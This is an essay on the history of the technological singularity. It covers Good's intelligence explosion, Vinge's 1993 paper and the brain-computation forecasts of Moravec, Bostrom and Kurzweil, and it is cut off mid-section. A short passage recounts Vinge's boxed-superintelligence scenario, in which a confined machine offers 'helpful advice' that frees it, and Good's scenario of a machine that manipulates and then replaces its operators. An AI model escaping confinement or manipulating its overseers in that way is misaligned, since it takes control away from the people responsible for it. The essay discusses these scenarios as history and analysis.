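# The technological singularity and the existential-risk agenda of the 2000s

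## The idea of a technological singularity, 1965 to 1993

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives change faster than humans can foresee or follow. In the usual version, engineers first build human-level AI, a machine that matches people across the general range of intellectual tasks. Soon after comes superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. From then on, machines do the inventing. Writers define the singularity differently, and a fair number of the disputes about it are over the definition.

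People who worried about human extinction had reason to care about such an intellect. If it can exist, most of the human future depends on what it does. A bad enough outcome would leave nobody to try again, while a good one might end disease, scarcity and many other dangers. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) wrote *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* on behalf of the Singularity Institute, a research organisation in San Francisco. They did not know exactly when the "intelligence explosion" would occur, but they wanted to work out how to make its consequences good. An intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which machines design better machines, which then design better ones again. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, introduced the phrase in 1965.

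### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, spent most of his pages on neural networks, memory and meaning. The argument that made the article famous takes up a single paragraph. In steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
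3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still. An "intelligence explosion" follows, and human intelligence falls far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Steps 1 to 3 are close to true by definition, but step 4 is a substantive claim. A machine that is a better designer than the people who built it can presumably build something better than itself. That supports one round of improvement, but a runaway requires each round to be enough to drive the next, and the definition doesn't establish how much better the next machine will be, what it will cost or how long it will take. The formal models of self-improvement that came decades later mostly depend on this point.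 Good wrote "unquestionably" here, although he had been less sure a few years before. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, in which case the main hope of explosive progress would lie with specially bred men and women, but he thought it "odds on" that there was no ceiling. He explained in a note that "explosive" meant far faster than anything that had yet happened in any science, which is a more modest claim than the word suggests.

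B. V. Bowden said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good answered that Bowden had overlooked the possibility of an intelligence explosion. If engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, Good thought it "fairly probable" that they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money, though he gave no calculation to support that figure.

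Good's proviso is strange, because the machine must already be docile before it can explain how people can keep it that way. He had thought about this more than the 1965 paragraph shows. *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), a lecture at IBM, already described the loop of machines designing machines. Good thought it would lead either to "a Utopia" or to "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled things. The important thing, he said, would be to give them the aim of serving human beings. He expected little warning, because a mechanical brain would probably not be really useful until it was near a critical size, and the world would then pass quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many. He therefore favoured work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, which would lengthen the transition and give people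 a chance to adapt.

By 1970 Good had an answer for those who proposed simply switching the power off. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about danger from AI, quotes his answer. The machine could recommend people to operate it, recommend paying them well, and later replace them with robots. Good concluded that people would have to watch the machine's "motivation", as they should with politicians, and he asked for an association to study the question.

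His predicted dates passed without the machine being built. In 1959 he guessed that it would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, if anyone managed it within a century. In 1962 he named 1978. In 1965 he thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. The argument in steps 1 to 5 doesn't depend on a date, so the failed forecasts don't affect it.

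### A remark of von Neumann's

The word "singularity" had a separate origin. Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a memorial to his friend the mathematician, recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology. He wrote that this progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human life could not continue in its familiar form.

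In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving well, as 1/x does at zero. An essential singularity is the most severe kind. The function e^(1/z), where z is a complex number, has one at z = 0. Inside any circle around that point, however small, the function comes arbitrarily close to every complex number, so it has no limit there, not even an infinite one. Ulam and von Neumann would both have known this, and the term suits a future that can't be predicted by extrapolation. But later writers have relied heavily on one sentence, which is Ulam's undated paraphrase of von Neumann and doesn't mention thinking machines. In the same memoir, Ulam recalled that von Neumann had wrongly thought another calamity extremely likely soon after the Second World War.

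Von Neumann came closer to Good's idea in lectures he gave in 1949, which Muehlhauser also quotes. He argued that the process by which automata build other automata degenerates below a certain size, but above that size it can become "explosive", with each machine producing others more complex than itself.

### Vinge's paper of 1993

Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, published a short piece on the singularity in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls it his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". Ten years later he gave the idea its standard form at a NASA-sponsored symposium. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that humans would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after.

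Vinge saw four ways to reach superhuman intelligence. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large networks, together with their users, might wake up as one entity. The connection between person and computer might grow so intimate that the user would count as superhuman. Or biologists might improve the natural brain. Vinge took the number of routes as a reason for confidence. This reason is weaker than it sounds, because by his own account the first three depend largely on better hardware and so would fail together if hardware stopped improving.

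Vinge also based his date largely on hardware, whose performance had followed an "amazingly steady curve" for decades, and he cited the roboticist Hans Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988). The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates. He would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030 (a window still open in 2026). He did not think fast enough chips would be sufficient. The software would take many false starts, he wrote, and self-aware machines would probably have to wait for hardware substantially more powerful than a brain. The hardware trend is therefore a much better guide to when an attempt becomes reasonable than to when it will succeed.

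Vinge used evolution to explain why progress would speed up once greater-than-human intelligence existed. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection works, while humans can run "what if's" in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such simulations much faster still would have roughly the same advantage over us that we have over animals, and it could also work on building a better mind.

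Vinge complained that Good had captured the essence of the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. He argued that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. This criticism is fair to Good's 1965 paragraph but less fair to Good himself, who had raised extermination in print in 1959.

### Neither prevented nor confined

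Vinge held that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He argued that even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it, each advance in automation would still bring an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a law against it would only guarantee that somebody else got there first. He offered no historical cases, and the argument depends on the strong premise that each party gains by going ahead even when it fears where everyone is heading.

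Vinge's case against confinement was a reply to Eric Drexler, the engineer who had popularised molecular nanotechnology, the proposed construction of machines to atomic precision. Drexler accepted that superhuman intelligences were coming and thought people could use them safely behind physical barriers or under built-in rules. Vinge asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house with only limited data access to the outside, where their masters think a million times more slowly. He argued that over years of subjective time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally set him free.

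A year of the prisoner's thought takes about 32 seconds of the jailers' time. If the jailers take a minute to answer a question, the prisoner has nearly two years to plan the next one.

Thinking faster would not by itself free the prisoner. He still learns about the world only through the channel his jailers leave open, and at their pace, and somebody outside has to act on his advice. Jailers who ignored all of it would be fairly safe, but they would have no reason to keep him, since the advice is what they wanted him for. The example matters because the same channel makes the machine both useful and dangerous, though Vinge left this implicit.

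Vinge called a human-like mind that merely runs faster "weakly superhuman". A strongly superhuman mind would be qualitatively better, though he admitted that he couldn't say precisely what it would be like. To illustrate the difference, he suggested imagining a dog's mind running at very high speed, and asked whether a thousand years of living as a dog would add up to any human insight.

Vinge thought that built-in rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it clearly less able than a machine without them, so competition would favour the more dangerous machine.

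### Signs that it is not coming

Vinge did try to describe the world in which he was wrong. The physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle might be right that machines cannot have minds. Or single neurons might do far more computing than most people believed, in which case the computers of 1992 could be as much as ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. The signs would then be these:

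- In the early 2000s the curves of hardware performance begin to level off, because engineers cannot automate the ever more complex work of designing chips.
- The world ends up with some very powerful hardware and no ability to push it further.
- Digital signal processing becomes awesome, yet nothing ever "wakes up" and no intellectual runaway begins.

He wrote that people would probably regard such a time as a golden age, and that it would also be the end of progress. One can measure the first two signs, but the third is hard to judge because he gave no test for waking up.

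Vinge also listed symptoms of an approaching singularity. Automation would replace higher and higher-level jobs, until only a small and shrinking elite did truly productive work. Radical ideas would become commonplace faster. They had taken decades to spread when he began writing, and now seemed to take about eighteen months, though he conceded that he might just be losing his imagination with age. Neither symptom is strong evidence, because ordinary automation and better communications would produce both for a while even if no singularity were coming.

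### Three meanings of one word

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a founder of the Singularity Institute, divided views of the singularity into three schools. LessWrong, a discussion site he started, attaches a name to each.

*Accelerating change*, the school of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, holds that technology speeds up its own development, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change lies ahead. In its strong form, the claim is that progress follows smooth, usually exponential curves that people can extend to make forecasts.

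Vinge's *event horizon* is a claim about what we can know of the future. In the *Omni* piece, which the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry reproduces in part, he compared the coming transition to the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole. A black hole's horizon is the boundary past which no light gets out. Vinge saw the barrier partly as a professional problem, because writers of "hard" science fiction, who worked by careful extrapolation, kept running into "an opaque wall across the future".

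The *intelligence explosion* is Good's, and is a claim about a mechanism.

The intelligence explosion, accelerating technology and the limit on prediction are separate claims. Good's argument needs no historical trend, and would hold even in a stagnant century if somebody built an ultraintelligent machine. Technology could also accelerate for a long time without any superhuman mind. Vinge thought that von Neumann had meant only this kind of acceleration, and that it would bring "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". The limit on prediction is hard to reconcile with a smooth curve of progress, since anyone who says that nobody can see past a certain point is badly placed to describe the decades after it. Most importantly, evidence for one claim is not evidence for the others, so a chart of chip speeds can't be used to show whether a machine can redesign itself.

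Vinge's paper draws on all three ideas. It uses the curve to date the singularity, the explosion to explain how it would happen, and the horizon to describe what would follow. Unsurprisingly, later authors mix them too. Some use the word "singularity" more narrowly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom reserved "the singularity hypothesis" for one scenario, in which an easily modified "seed AI" improves itself in ever faster rounds and reaches radical superintelligence within weeks or hours. Writers on the subject now call the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence the "takeoff", and disagree about how long it would take.

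### Hope, fear and the transhumanists

Good opened his 1965 article with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Two pages later he valued the machine at a "megakeynes", a million times the value to the world of the economist J. M. Keynes, which someone had estimated at 100,000 million pounds or more. He reasoned that the machine would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, but added that "the sign is uncertain" because the human race might instead become redundant.

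Vinge was just as divided. He thought physical extinction was one possibility after the singularity, and perhaps not the scariest. He pointed to the different ways people treat animals, and imagined human-equivalent minds used only for signal processing inside larger ones. He also imagined people becoming posthumans, beings whose capacities far exceed those of present humans, and living as long as the universe allowed. Even this made him uneasy, because a mind that never grew would end up like a repeating tape loop, and one that grew enough might feel little kinship with the person it had been.

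Vinge had hoped that what he called intelligence amplification, improving people through networks and interfaces, would prove safer than building a superhuman machine. He decided that it was probably easier, but that it might create a sinister elite, and that a machine built from scratch might be kinder than an enhanced human shaped by millions of years of deadly competition. In his view, people could not stop the singularity, but they would set it off and so had some limited freedom to try to choose the starting conditions.

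The readers who took this most seriously were transhumanists, who hold that humans may and should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and fixed intelligence. The first important organised group was the Extropians, a circle around the philosopher Max More. They launched a mailing list in 1991, and according to Muehlhauser, many of the ideas that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others later developed in public first appeared there. Subscribers agreed to keep the early discussions private, so it is hard to establish who originated which ideas. In 1998 Bostrom and another philosopher, David Pearce, founded the World Transhumanist Association to give the movement a more academic organisation.

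## Dating machine intelligence from the computing power of the brain, 1997 and 1998

Vinge had based his date on the trend in hardware. In late 1997 Moravec and Bostrom each worked out when that trend would reach the brain, and both published their sums the following year. They estimated how many operations a second a computer would need to do the brain's work, looked up how fast current machines were and how often that speed doubled, and counted the doublings:

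year = starting year + doubling time × log₂(speed needed ÷ speed now)

Here log₂ gives the number of doublings between the two speeds. A tenfold error in the estimate of the brain's speed shifts the forecast by only 3.3 doublings, or three to five years if speed doubles every 12 to 18 months. An error in the doubling time lengthens or shortens the whole predicted wait in proportion. The formula has no term for the program that the machine would run.

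The doubling time comes from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. People often use the term loosely for the growth of computing power per dollar. Speeds below are in operations per second (ops) or millions of instructions per second (MIPS), and forecasters treat an operation and an instruction as roughly equivalent. Kurzweil used the same method with his own estimate of the brain's computing power.

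### Moravec's retina

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) began with the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understood it unusually well, and existing robot-vision software did similar work, so he could compare the two directly.

1. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina. Each signals an edge or a movement in its own patch of the image.
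2. A robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions to make one such detection, so a whole image takes 100 million.
3. The retina processes about ten images a second. That makes 10⁶ × 100 × 10 = 10⁹ instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
4. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Matching it should therefore take 10¹⁴ instructions a second, or 100 million MIPS.

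This comes to 1,000 instructions a second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. Moravec admitted that this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. He based his figure on very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

Moravec checked his estimate against chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in May 1997, examined 200 million positions a second, and ordinary chess programs used about 16,000 instructions per position. At that rate, Deep Blue was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS at chess, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for a whole brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, and took the close match as support for his estimate.

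This is a weak check, because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency and the figure of one thirtieth was derived from the estimate it is meant to test. If the retina-based estimate had been ten times higher, an efficiency of one three-hundredth would have sounded just as plausible. The chess match might be evidence against estimates far below 3 million MIPS, but only if Kasparov's way of choosing moves took about as much computing as Deep Blue's enormous search.

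The largest supercomputers of 1998 already ran at a few million MIPS, but Moravec doubted that anyone would use a $20 million machine to imitate one person when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans" were available. He therefore estimated when 100 million MIPS would cost about $1,000, and arrived at the 2020s. One can roughly reproduce this estimate from the 500 MIPS he gave for an individual AI program in 1998. Reaching 100 million MIPS from there takes nearly 18 doublings, which would end around 2015 at the 12-month pace of the late 1990s, around 2024 at the 18-month pace of the 1980s, and around 2033 at the two-year pace of the decades before that.

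Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled that in the 1970s he had estimated the brain's computing power at 10¹² ops by counting its switching operations. For *Mind Children* he scaled up from the retina by the number of neurons and got 10¹³. He then scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 10¹⁴. He also lowered the target price from $10,000 to $1,000. The last two changes made the goal a hundred times harder, but the predicted date moved only from "2020 or 2030" to about 2030, because computing had become cheaper faster than he expected.

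### What if neurons compute more?

The journal published Moravec's paper with comments from readers. The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, complained that Moravec had not tried to anticipate objections, and Moravec agreed that he had written a popular chapter. Other readers raised objections. Paul Hughes asked why Moravec treated a neuron as an on/off switch when each one contains a network of microtubules, protein tubes that might take part in its computing. If they did, Hughes thought, Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power would have to rise at least a hundredfold.

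Moravec replied that he had started with what the whole retina does, rather than with neurons, and asked what a computer needs to do the same. The million detections therefore already included the useful results of whatever goes on inside retinal cells. Wlodzislaw Duch, who worked on computational intelligence, added that microtubules occur in all complex cells, so they could hardly explain why minds depend on brains in particular.

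This answers Hughes fairly well, but the estimate still depends on biologists having a complete list of what the retina does, and on the rest of the brain doing about as much computing for its size. Both assumptions look shaky. Joseph Carlsmith re-examined the calculation in 2020 in Open Philanthropy's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* He pointed out that the retina also anticipates motion, adapts to changes in light and signals when an expected stimulus fails to appear. Researchers had since trained neural networks to predict the firing of retinal cells. He roughly estimated that versions of these networks for a whole retina would need 10¹³ or 10¹⁴ operations a second, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure. Carlsmith gave this estimate little weight because predicting the exact firing of cells is a different task from detecting edges, and nobody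 had shown that the networks needed to be so large.

Scaling from the retina to the whole brain adds its own uncertainty. With Moravec's 10⁹ for the retina, scaling by number of neurons gives 10¹² to 10¹³ for the brain, scaling by volume gives 4 × 10¹² to 10¹⁴, and scaling by number of synapses, the connections between neurons, gives 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵. Moravec defended volume by arguing that evolution can make two small neurons as easily as one large one, so it should get the most computing from each unit of volume. Anders Sandberg, another of the commentators, preferred to count neurons and thought this would raise the estimate, but by his own numbers the estimate falls. He also tried a separate count, based on signals between columns of cells in the cortex, and got 10¹⁶.

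Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain, given the right software. He put the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ at under 10%. If 10¹⁵ is right, Moravec's estimate was too low by a factor of ten, which makes his date a few years too early. That is a good result for such a short calculation, and it suggests that the brain estimate is not the main weakness of the method.

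### Bostrom's upper bound

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, counted the brain's parts. He took 10¹¹ neurons with 5 × 10³ synapses each, signals crossing each synapse 100 times a second, and about 5 bits of information in each signal:

10¹¹ × 5,000 × 100 × 5 = 2.5 × 10¹⁷

He wrote this as 10¹⁷ ops, counting each bit as an operation. He thought the true value could not be much higher but might be much lower. His reason was that large groups of neurons often fire together so that their signal stands out from the noise, and a program would not need to copy that redundancy. He used Moravec's 10¹⁴ as his lower figure.

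Counting parts can give a badly wrong estimate of a device's computing power when nobody knows how the device works. Open Philanthropy's report applies the same method to a modern graphics chip, the V100, which has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and a clock that ticks 10⁹ times a second. Assuming one operation per transistor per tick gives 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, but the chip performs about 10¹⁴. The estimate can also be too low if the parts do more than the person counting them assumes.

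Bostrom started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which ran at 1.5 teraops (1.5 × 10¹² ops), and used two doubling times.

| Speed needed | Doublings from 1.5 teraops | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ ops (Moravec) | 6.1 | 2004 | 2007 (Bostrom gave 2008) |
| 2.5 × 10¹⁷ ops (Bostrom) | 17.3 | 2015 | 2024 |

His dates for the high figure, 2015 and 2024, fit the unrounded 2.5 × 10¹⁷, whereas the rounded 10¹⁷ would give 2014 and 2022. All these dates are for the world's best supercomputer, and he allowed up to ten more years for AI researchers to get such a machine.

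Bostrom expected existing silicon technology to reach its physical limit in about 2007, but he listed several possible successors, and computing had already moved from relays to vacuum tubes to transistors while staying on the same trend. He thought that Moore's law probably had little predictive power beyond the next fifteen years. Speeds might well keep doubling after 2012, but one couldn't use the law to argue that they would. His dates based on the low estimate of the brain's computing power fall within those fifteen years, but those based on the high estimate fall later. For that later period, he thought forecasters should look at what is physically feasible and accept a wider margin of error.

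Two years later, in *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, Bostrom (2000) used what he called a conservative doubling time of two years and still expected hardware to reach the upper estimate of 10¹⁷ ops before 2019. The calculation gives that date only if the doublings start from Blue Gene, a machine of more than 10¹⁵ ops that IBM hoped to finish around 2005. The fastest computer running in 2000 did about 10¹³ ops, and doubling that every two years gives 10¹⁷ in about 2027.

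### The missing program

Neither author thought that speed alone would make a computer intelligent. John McCarthy, a founder of AI and Moravec's adviser, thought that existing computers were already powerful enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. He joked that these would take two Newtons and three Einsteins. Moravec thought that the main obstacle was a lack of computing power.

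His evidence was what he called "the big freeze", the period from 1960 to 1990 when AI programs ran at about 1 MIPS, roughly the power of an insect's brain. Computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful in those years, but AI researchers moved to ever cheaper machines, from mainframes costing millions to desktop computers costing $1,000. After 1990 the power available to them doubled every year, and machines soon read print, recognised speech and drove cross-country. Bostrom adopted the argument and concluded that the cause of AI's past failure would soon be gone, which doesn't quite follow. If the hardware was far too weak, the early projects would have failed even if they had other problems, so we can't infer from their failure that hardware was the only one.

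Hanson objected that Moravec's examples, such as chess, vision, speech and handwriting, came from fields that many AI researchers had avoided because they thought computing power was the limit there. Those researchers had chosen problems that they thought depended on how much a program knew, and he said Moravec had given no reason to expect progress on those problems to follow the speed of computers. Hanson also asked whether, if speed set the pace, one should sack most researchers and give the rest supercomputers. In Moravec's reply, a thousand researchers on ordinary machines reach human-level AI in year 20. If ten researchers share the whole budget instead, they have the hardware by year 14 but can't do enough trial and error to use it. Moravec still thought that computing power set the pace under the conditions of the time, but in this answer he conceded that the date also depends on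 how many people are searching and how lucky they are.

A later test with chess programs gives some support to each side. The AI researcher Paul Christiano described it in a comment on Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). Someone could have won the 1995 world computer chess championship on about a fiftieth of the winner's spending on computing by using modern software, or on less than a thousandth by using modern hardware. For matching the programs of 2015, however, software looks far more important, because the old programs can't make good use of so much extra computing power.

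Bostrom also tried to estimate when the software would be ready. He thought engineers could copy the brain's general principles without copying every detail. They would need a suitable initial structure, the brain's learning rules (of which there might be only two or three), and plenty of sensory input, which cameras and microphones could already supply. The danger was that evolution had given the brain a hopelessly complicated structure at birth, but he cited evidence that the cortex is flexible. When experimenters rerouted visual signals into the auditory cortex of newborn ferrets, that cortex became sensitive to visual features, and people blind from an early age use their visual cortex to read Braille. He concluded that the necessary neuroscience might be available in about fifteen years, by 2012, and called this "a wild guess".

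The ferret experiments do suggest that much of the cortex learns its job, but they don't identify the learning rule, and the forecast needed an estimate of how long finding it would take. That kind of search can be hard even for a very small animal. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Open Philanthropy's report notes that by 2020 nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations. Computing power was hardly the obstacle. Bostrom also thought that backpropagation, the standard way to train artificial neural networks, worked badly beyond a few thousand neurons. Engineers later used it to train the very large networks behind modern AI, which copy the brain only loosely, so progress in AI did not depend on solving the neuroscience first.

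Bostrom updated the paper with four postscripts. In those of 1998 and 2000, he reported that hardware was on or ahead of schedule. By October 2005 IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ ops, passing Moravec's figure, but Bostrom saw no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. He also mentioned the Blue Brain project to simulate a small piece of cortex in fine biological detail. Simulating a whole brain at that level of detail would need about 2 × 10¹⁹ ops, roughly a hundred times his upper bound. In March 2008 he explained that he had outlined "the case for" superintelligence in the first third of the century but did not deny that there was a case against it. Overall, he thought the chance of superintelligence by 2033 was less than 50%.

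Moravec's writings leave room for dispute about how much he predicted. In Yudkowsky's essay, a set of invented dialogues, Moravec predicts strong AI for about 2010. Readers objected that he had forecast only sufficiently powerful hardware, in a supercomputer before 2010 and in a $1,000 machine by 2030. In his replies to the commentators he wrote of working patiently "towards AI around 2020", but in the paper itself he allowed another half century for machines to overtake people at everything.

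Later forecasters tried to include the missing program in their calculations. In machine learning, training produces most of the program, and it takes far more computing than running the system afterwards. Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague, therefore estimated in 2020 when people could afford to train a system of the necessary size. According to *Biological Anchors*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, she gave "transformative AI" a 10% chance by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. Alexander later said in the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026) that her report had been right about a great deal, including the AI boom, but that a date around the 2050s "no longer seems plausible" because it is too late.

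## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns and the date 2045

Moravec and Bostrom extended the trend in computer speed without a theory of why it should last, and Bostrom didn't trust it beyond about fifteen years. Kurzweil thought he had such a theory, and in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) he argued that technology speeds up its own development and that computing was only the best-measured example. He expanded the argument to book length in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). There he defined the singularity as a future period in which technological change is so fast and its effects so deep that it permanently transforms human life, and he set the date at 2045.

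### The law and its data

Kurzweil's argument started from evolution, both biological and technological. Each stage produces better methods that the next stage uses, as engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's. Progress therefore accelerates, and its "returns", such as speed or cheapness, grow exponentially. People also invest more in a technology as it becomes more cost-effective. Kurzweil thought this produced a second level of growth, in which the growth rate itself rises exponentially.

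Kurzweil accepted that progress with any one method follows an S-curve, starting slowly, growing rapidly and then levelling off near some ceiling. But he argued that engineers then turn to a new method, in what he called a paradigm shift, and growth continues. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to take over.

Kurzweil's main evidence was a chart of 49 well-known calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. For each he worked out how many calculations a second $1,000 would buy, in constant dollars. The machines covered five technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. He used a logarithmic scale, on which steady exponential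 growth would make a straight line, but the points curved upwards.

The trend had already survived four changes of technology, which is a good reason to doubt that growth in computing must stop when transistors can't shrink any further. It is much weaker evidence for a law of accelerating returns. Four replacements that arrived in time don't guarantee a fifth, and a chart of computers is little evidence about evolution in general.

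### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil also estimated that the overall rate of technical progress was doubling every decade. He concluded that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of 2000. One can check the sum. If the rate *t* years after 2000 is 2^(t/10), the total for the century is

∫₀¹⁰⁰ 2^(t/10) dt = (10 / ln 2) × (2¹⁰ − 1) ≈ 14,800 years

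Kurzweil seems to have counted each decade at the rate reached at its end, since that gives 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years of progress. The same method reproduces two of his other figures: twenty years of progress for the whole twentieth century, and a century of progress in the 25 years after 2000. With smooth growth, the twentieth century contains only about 14 years of progress, and a century of progress after 2000 takes about 30 years.

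An error of a third hardly matters in a forecast like this. A bigger problem is that years of progress, unlike calculations per dollar, have no agreed measure, so it is hard to say what observation would show that the rate had failed to double.

In the book, Kurzweil wrote that the next twenty years' worth of progress would take fourteen years, and the same amount again only seven. The historian Michael Bess objected in *Appendix L* that this reasoning, taken literally and extended, soon becomes absurd. If every further batch took half as long as the one before, the waits would add up to 28 years (14 + 7 + 3.5 + …), and progress would be infinite by 2028. Kurzweil's rounded figures are easy to misread this way, but his rule is that the rate of progress doubles every decade. The waits are then roughly 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, and their sum grows without limit, so the rule doesn't imply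 infinite progress by any date.

### A model of accelerating growth

The mathematics is in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to the book. Kurzweil used *V* for the power of computers per dollar and *W* for the world's knowledge of how to build them. He assumed that power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows in proportion to power:

V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V

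Substituting the first equation into the second gives

dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t)

This is ordinary exponential growth, like compound interest. Kurzweil then added *N*, the resources that people spend on computing, and assumed that these grow exponentially too:

N = c₃e^(c₄t) and dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W

The solution has an exponential inside an exponential:

W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)(e^(c₄t) − 1)]

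Knowledge now grows at an increasing percentage rate, but it is finite at every date. To become infinite in a finite time, its growth has to depend more strongly on existing knowledge, as in Kurzweil's example dW/dt = W^a with *a* greater than 1. When a = 2, the solution is W = W₀/(1 − W₀t), which becomes infinite at t = 1/W₀. *W* also becomes infinite in a finite time if its growth rate is an exponential function of *W*. Kurzweil rejected both equations because matter and energy appear to be finite and because the trends so far fitted a double exponential. In his version of the singularity, knowledge stays finite, but its growth becomes so steep that it looks vertical to people who have not enhanced their own minds.

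Kurzweil believed that technology was just reaching the "knee of the curve", where exponential growth becomes noticeable and then explosive. But an exponential curve has no knee, because the place where it seems to turn upwards depends on the scale of the vertical axis. Somebody in 1950 could have drawn the same chart with the knee at 1950.

Kurzweil called his starting assumption conservative, since independent improvements multiply one another's effects instead of adding to them. But it is optimistic in another respect, because he made no allowance for discoveries becoming harder as the easy ones run out. If the rate at which knowledge grew were only the square root of existing knowledge, dW/dt = W^½, knowledge would grow roughly as the square of time, with no explosion. Nothing in the model determines which exponent is right, and step 4 of Good's argument has the same gap.

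### The fitted curve

Kurzweil found that this formula matched the twentieth-century data, where *S* is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys:

S = 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((Year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

For 2023, 20.40/6.00 is 3.4, and 3.4 to the power 1.23 is about 4.505. Multiplying by 6 gives 27.03, and subtracting 11 leaves an exponent of 16.03, so $1,000 buys about 10¹⁶ calculations a second. The slope of the curve also gives the doubling time at each date.

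| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 10⁻⁵ | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 11 months |
| 2045 | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 8 months |
| 2049 | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 8 months |

Kurzweil estimated the computing power of a human brain at 10¹⁶ calculations per second, between Moravec's estimate and Bostrom's upper one. In 2001 he had used 2 × 10¹⁶, based on 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. Halving the estimate moves the date by less than a year. He thought that simulating the important details of every neuron would take about 10¹⁹ calculations per second, which the curve reaches in 2031 or 2032.

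The upward bend matters much more for the later dates. If speed per dollar had kept doubling every 1.2 years, as it did on his curve in 2000, $1,000 would buy the computing power of one brain in 2026, only three years later than he predicted. The date for 10²⁶ calculations a second, his figure for ten billion brains, would move from 2049 to about 2066. Kurzweil also assumed that after 2000 computers would increasingly do the kind of calculation that neural networks need, which he expected to be at least a hundred times cheaper than conventional calculation. He reckoned that this made his dates about six years earlier.

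The curve fits Kurzweil's data, but it doesn't fit his explanation very well. In the model, the growth rate of computer power is proportional to spending. Kurzweil expected spending on computing to rise about tenfold between 2005 and 2030, which should make the growth rate about ten times as high. On the fitted curve, the growth rate rises by just over a third. Either extra spending raises the growth rate far less than proportionally, or something other than spending caused the acceleration.

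### How he reached 2029

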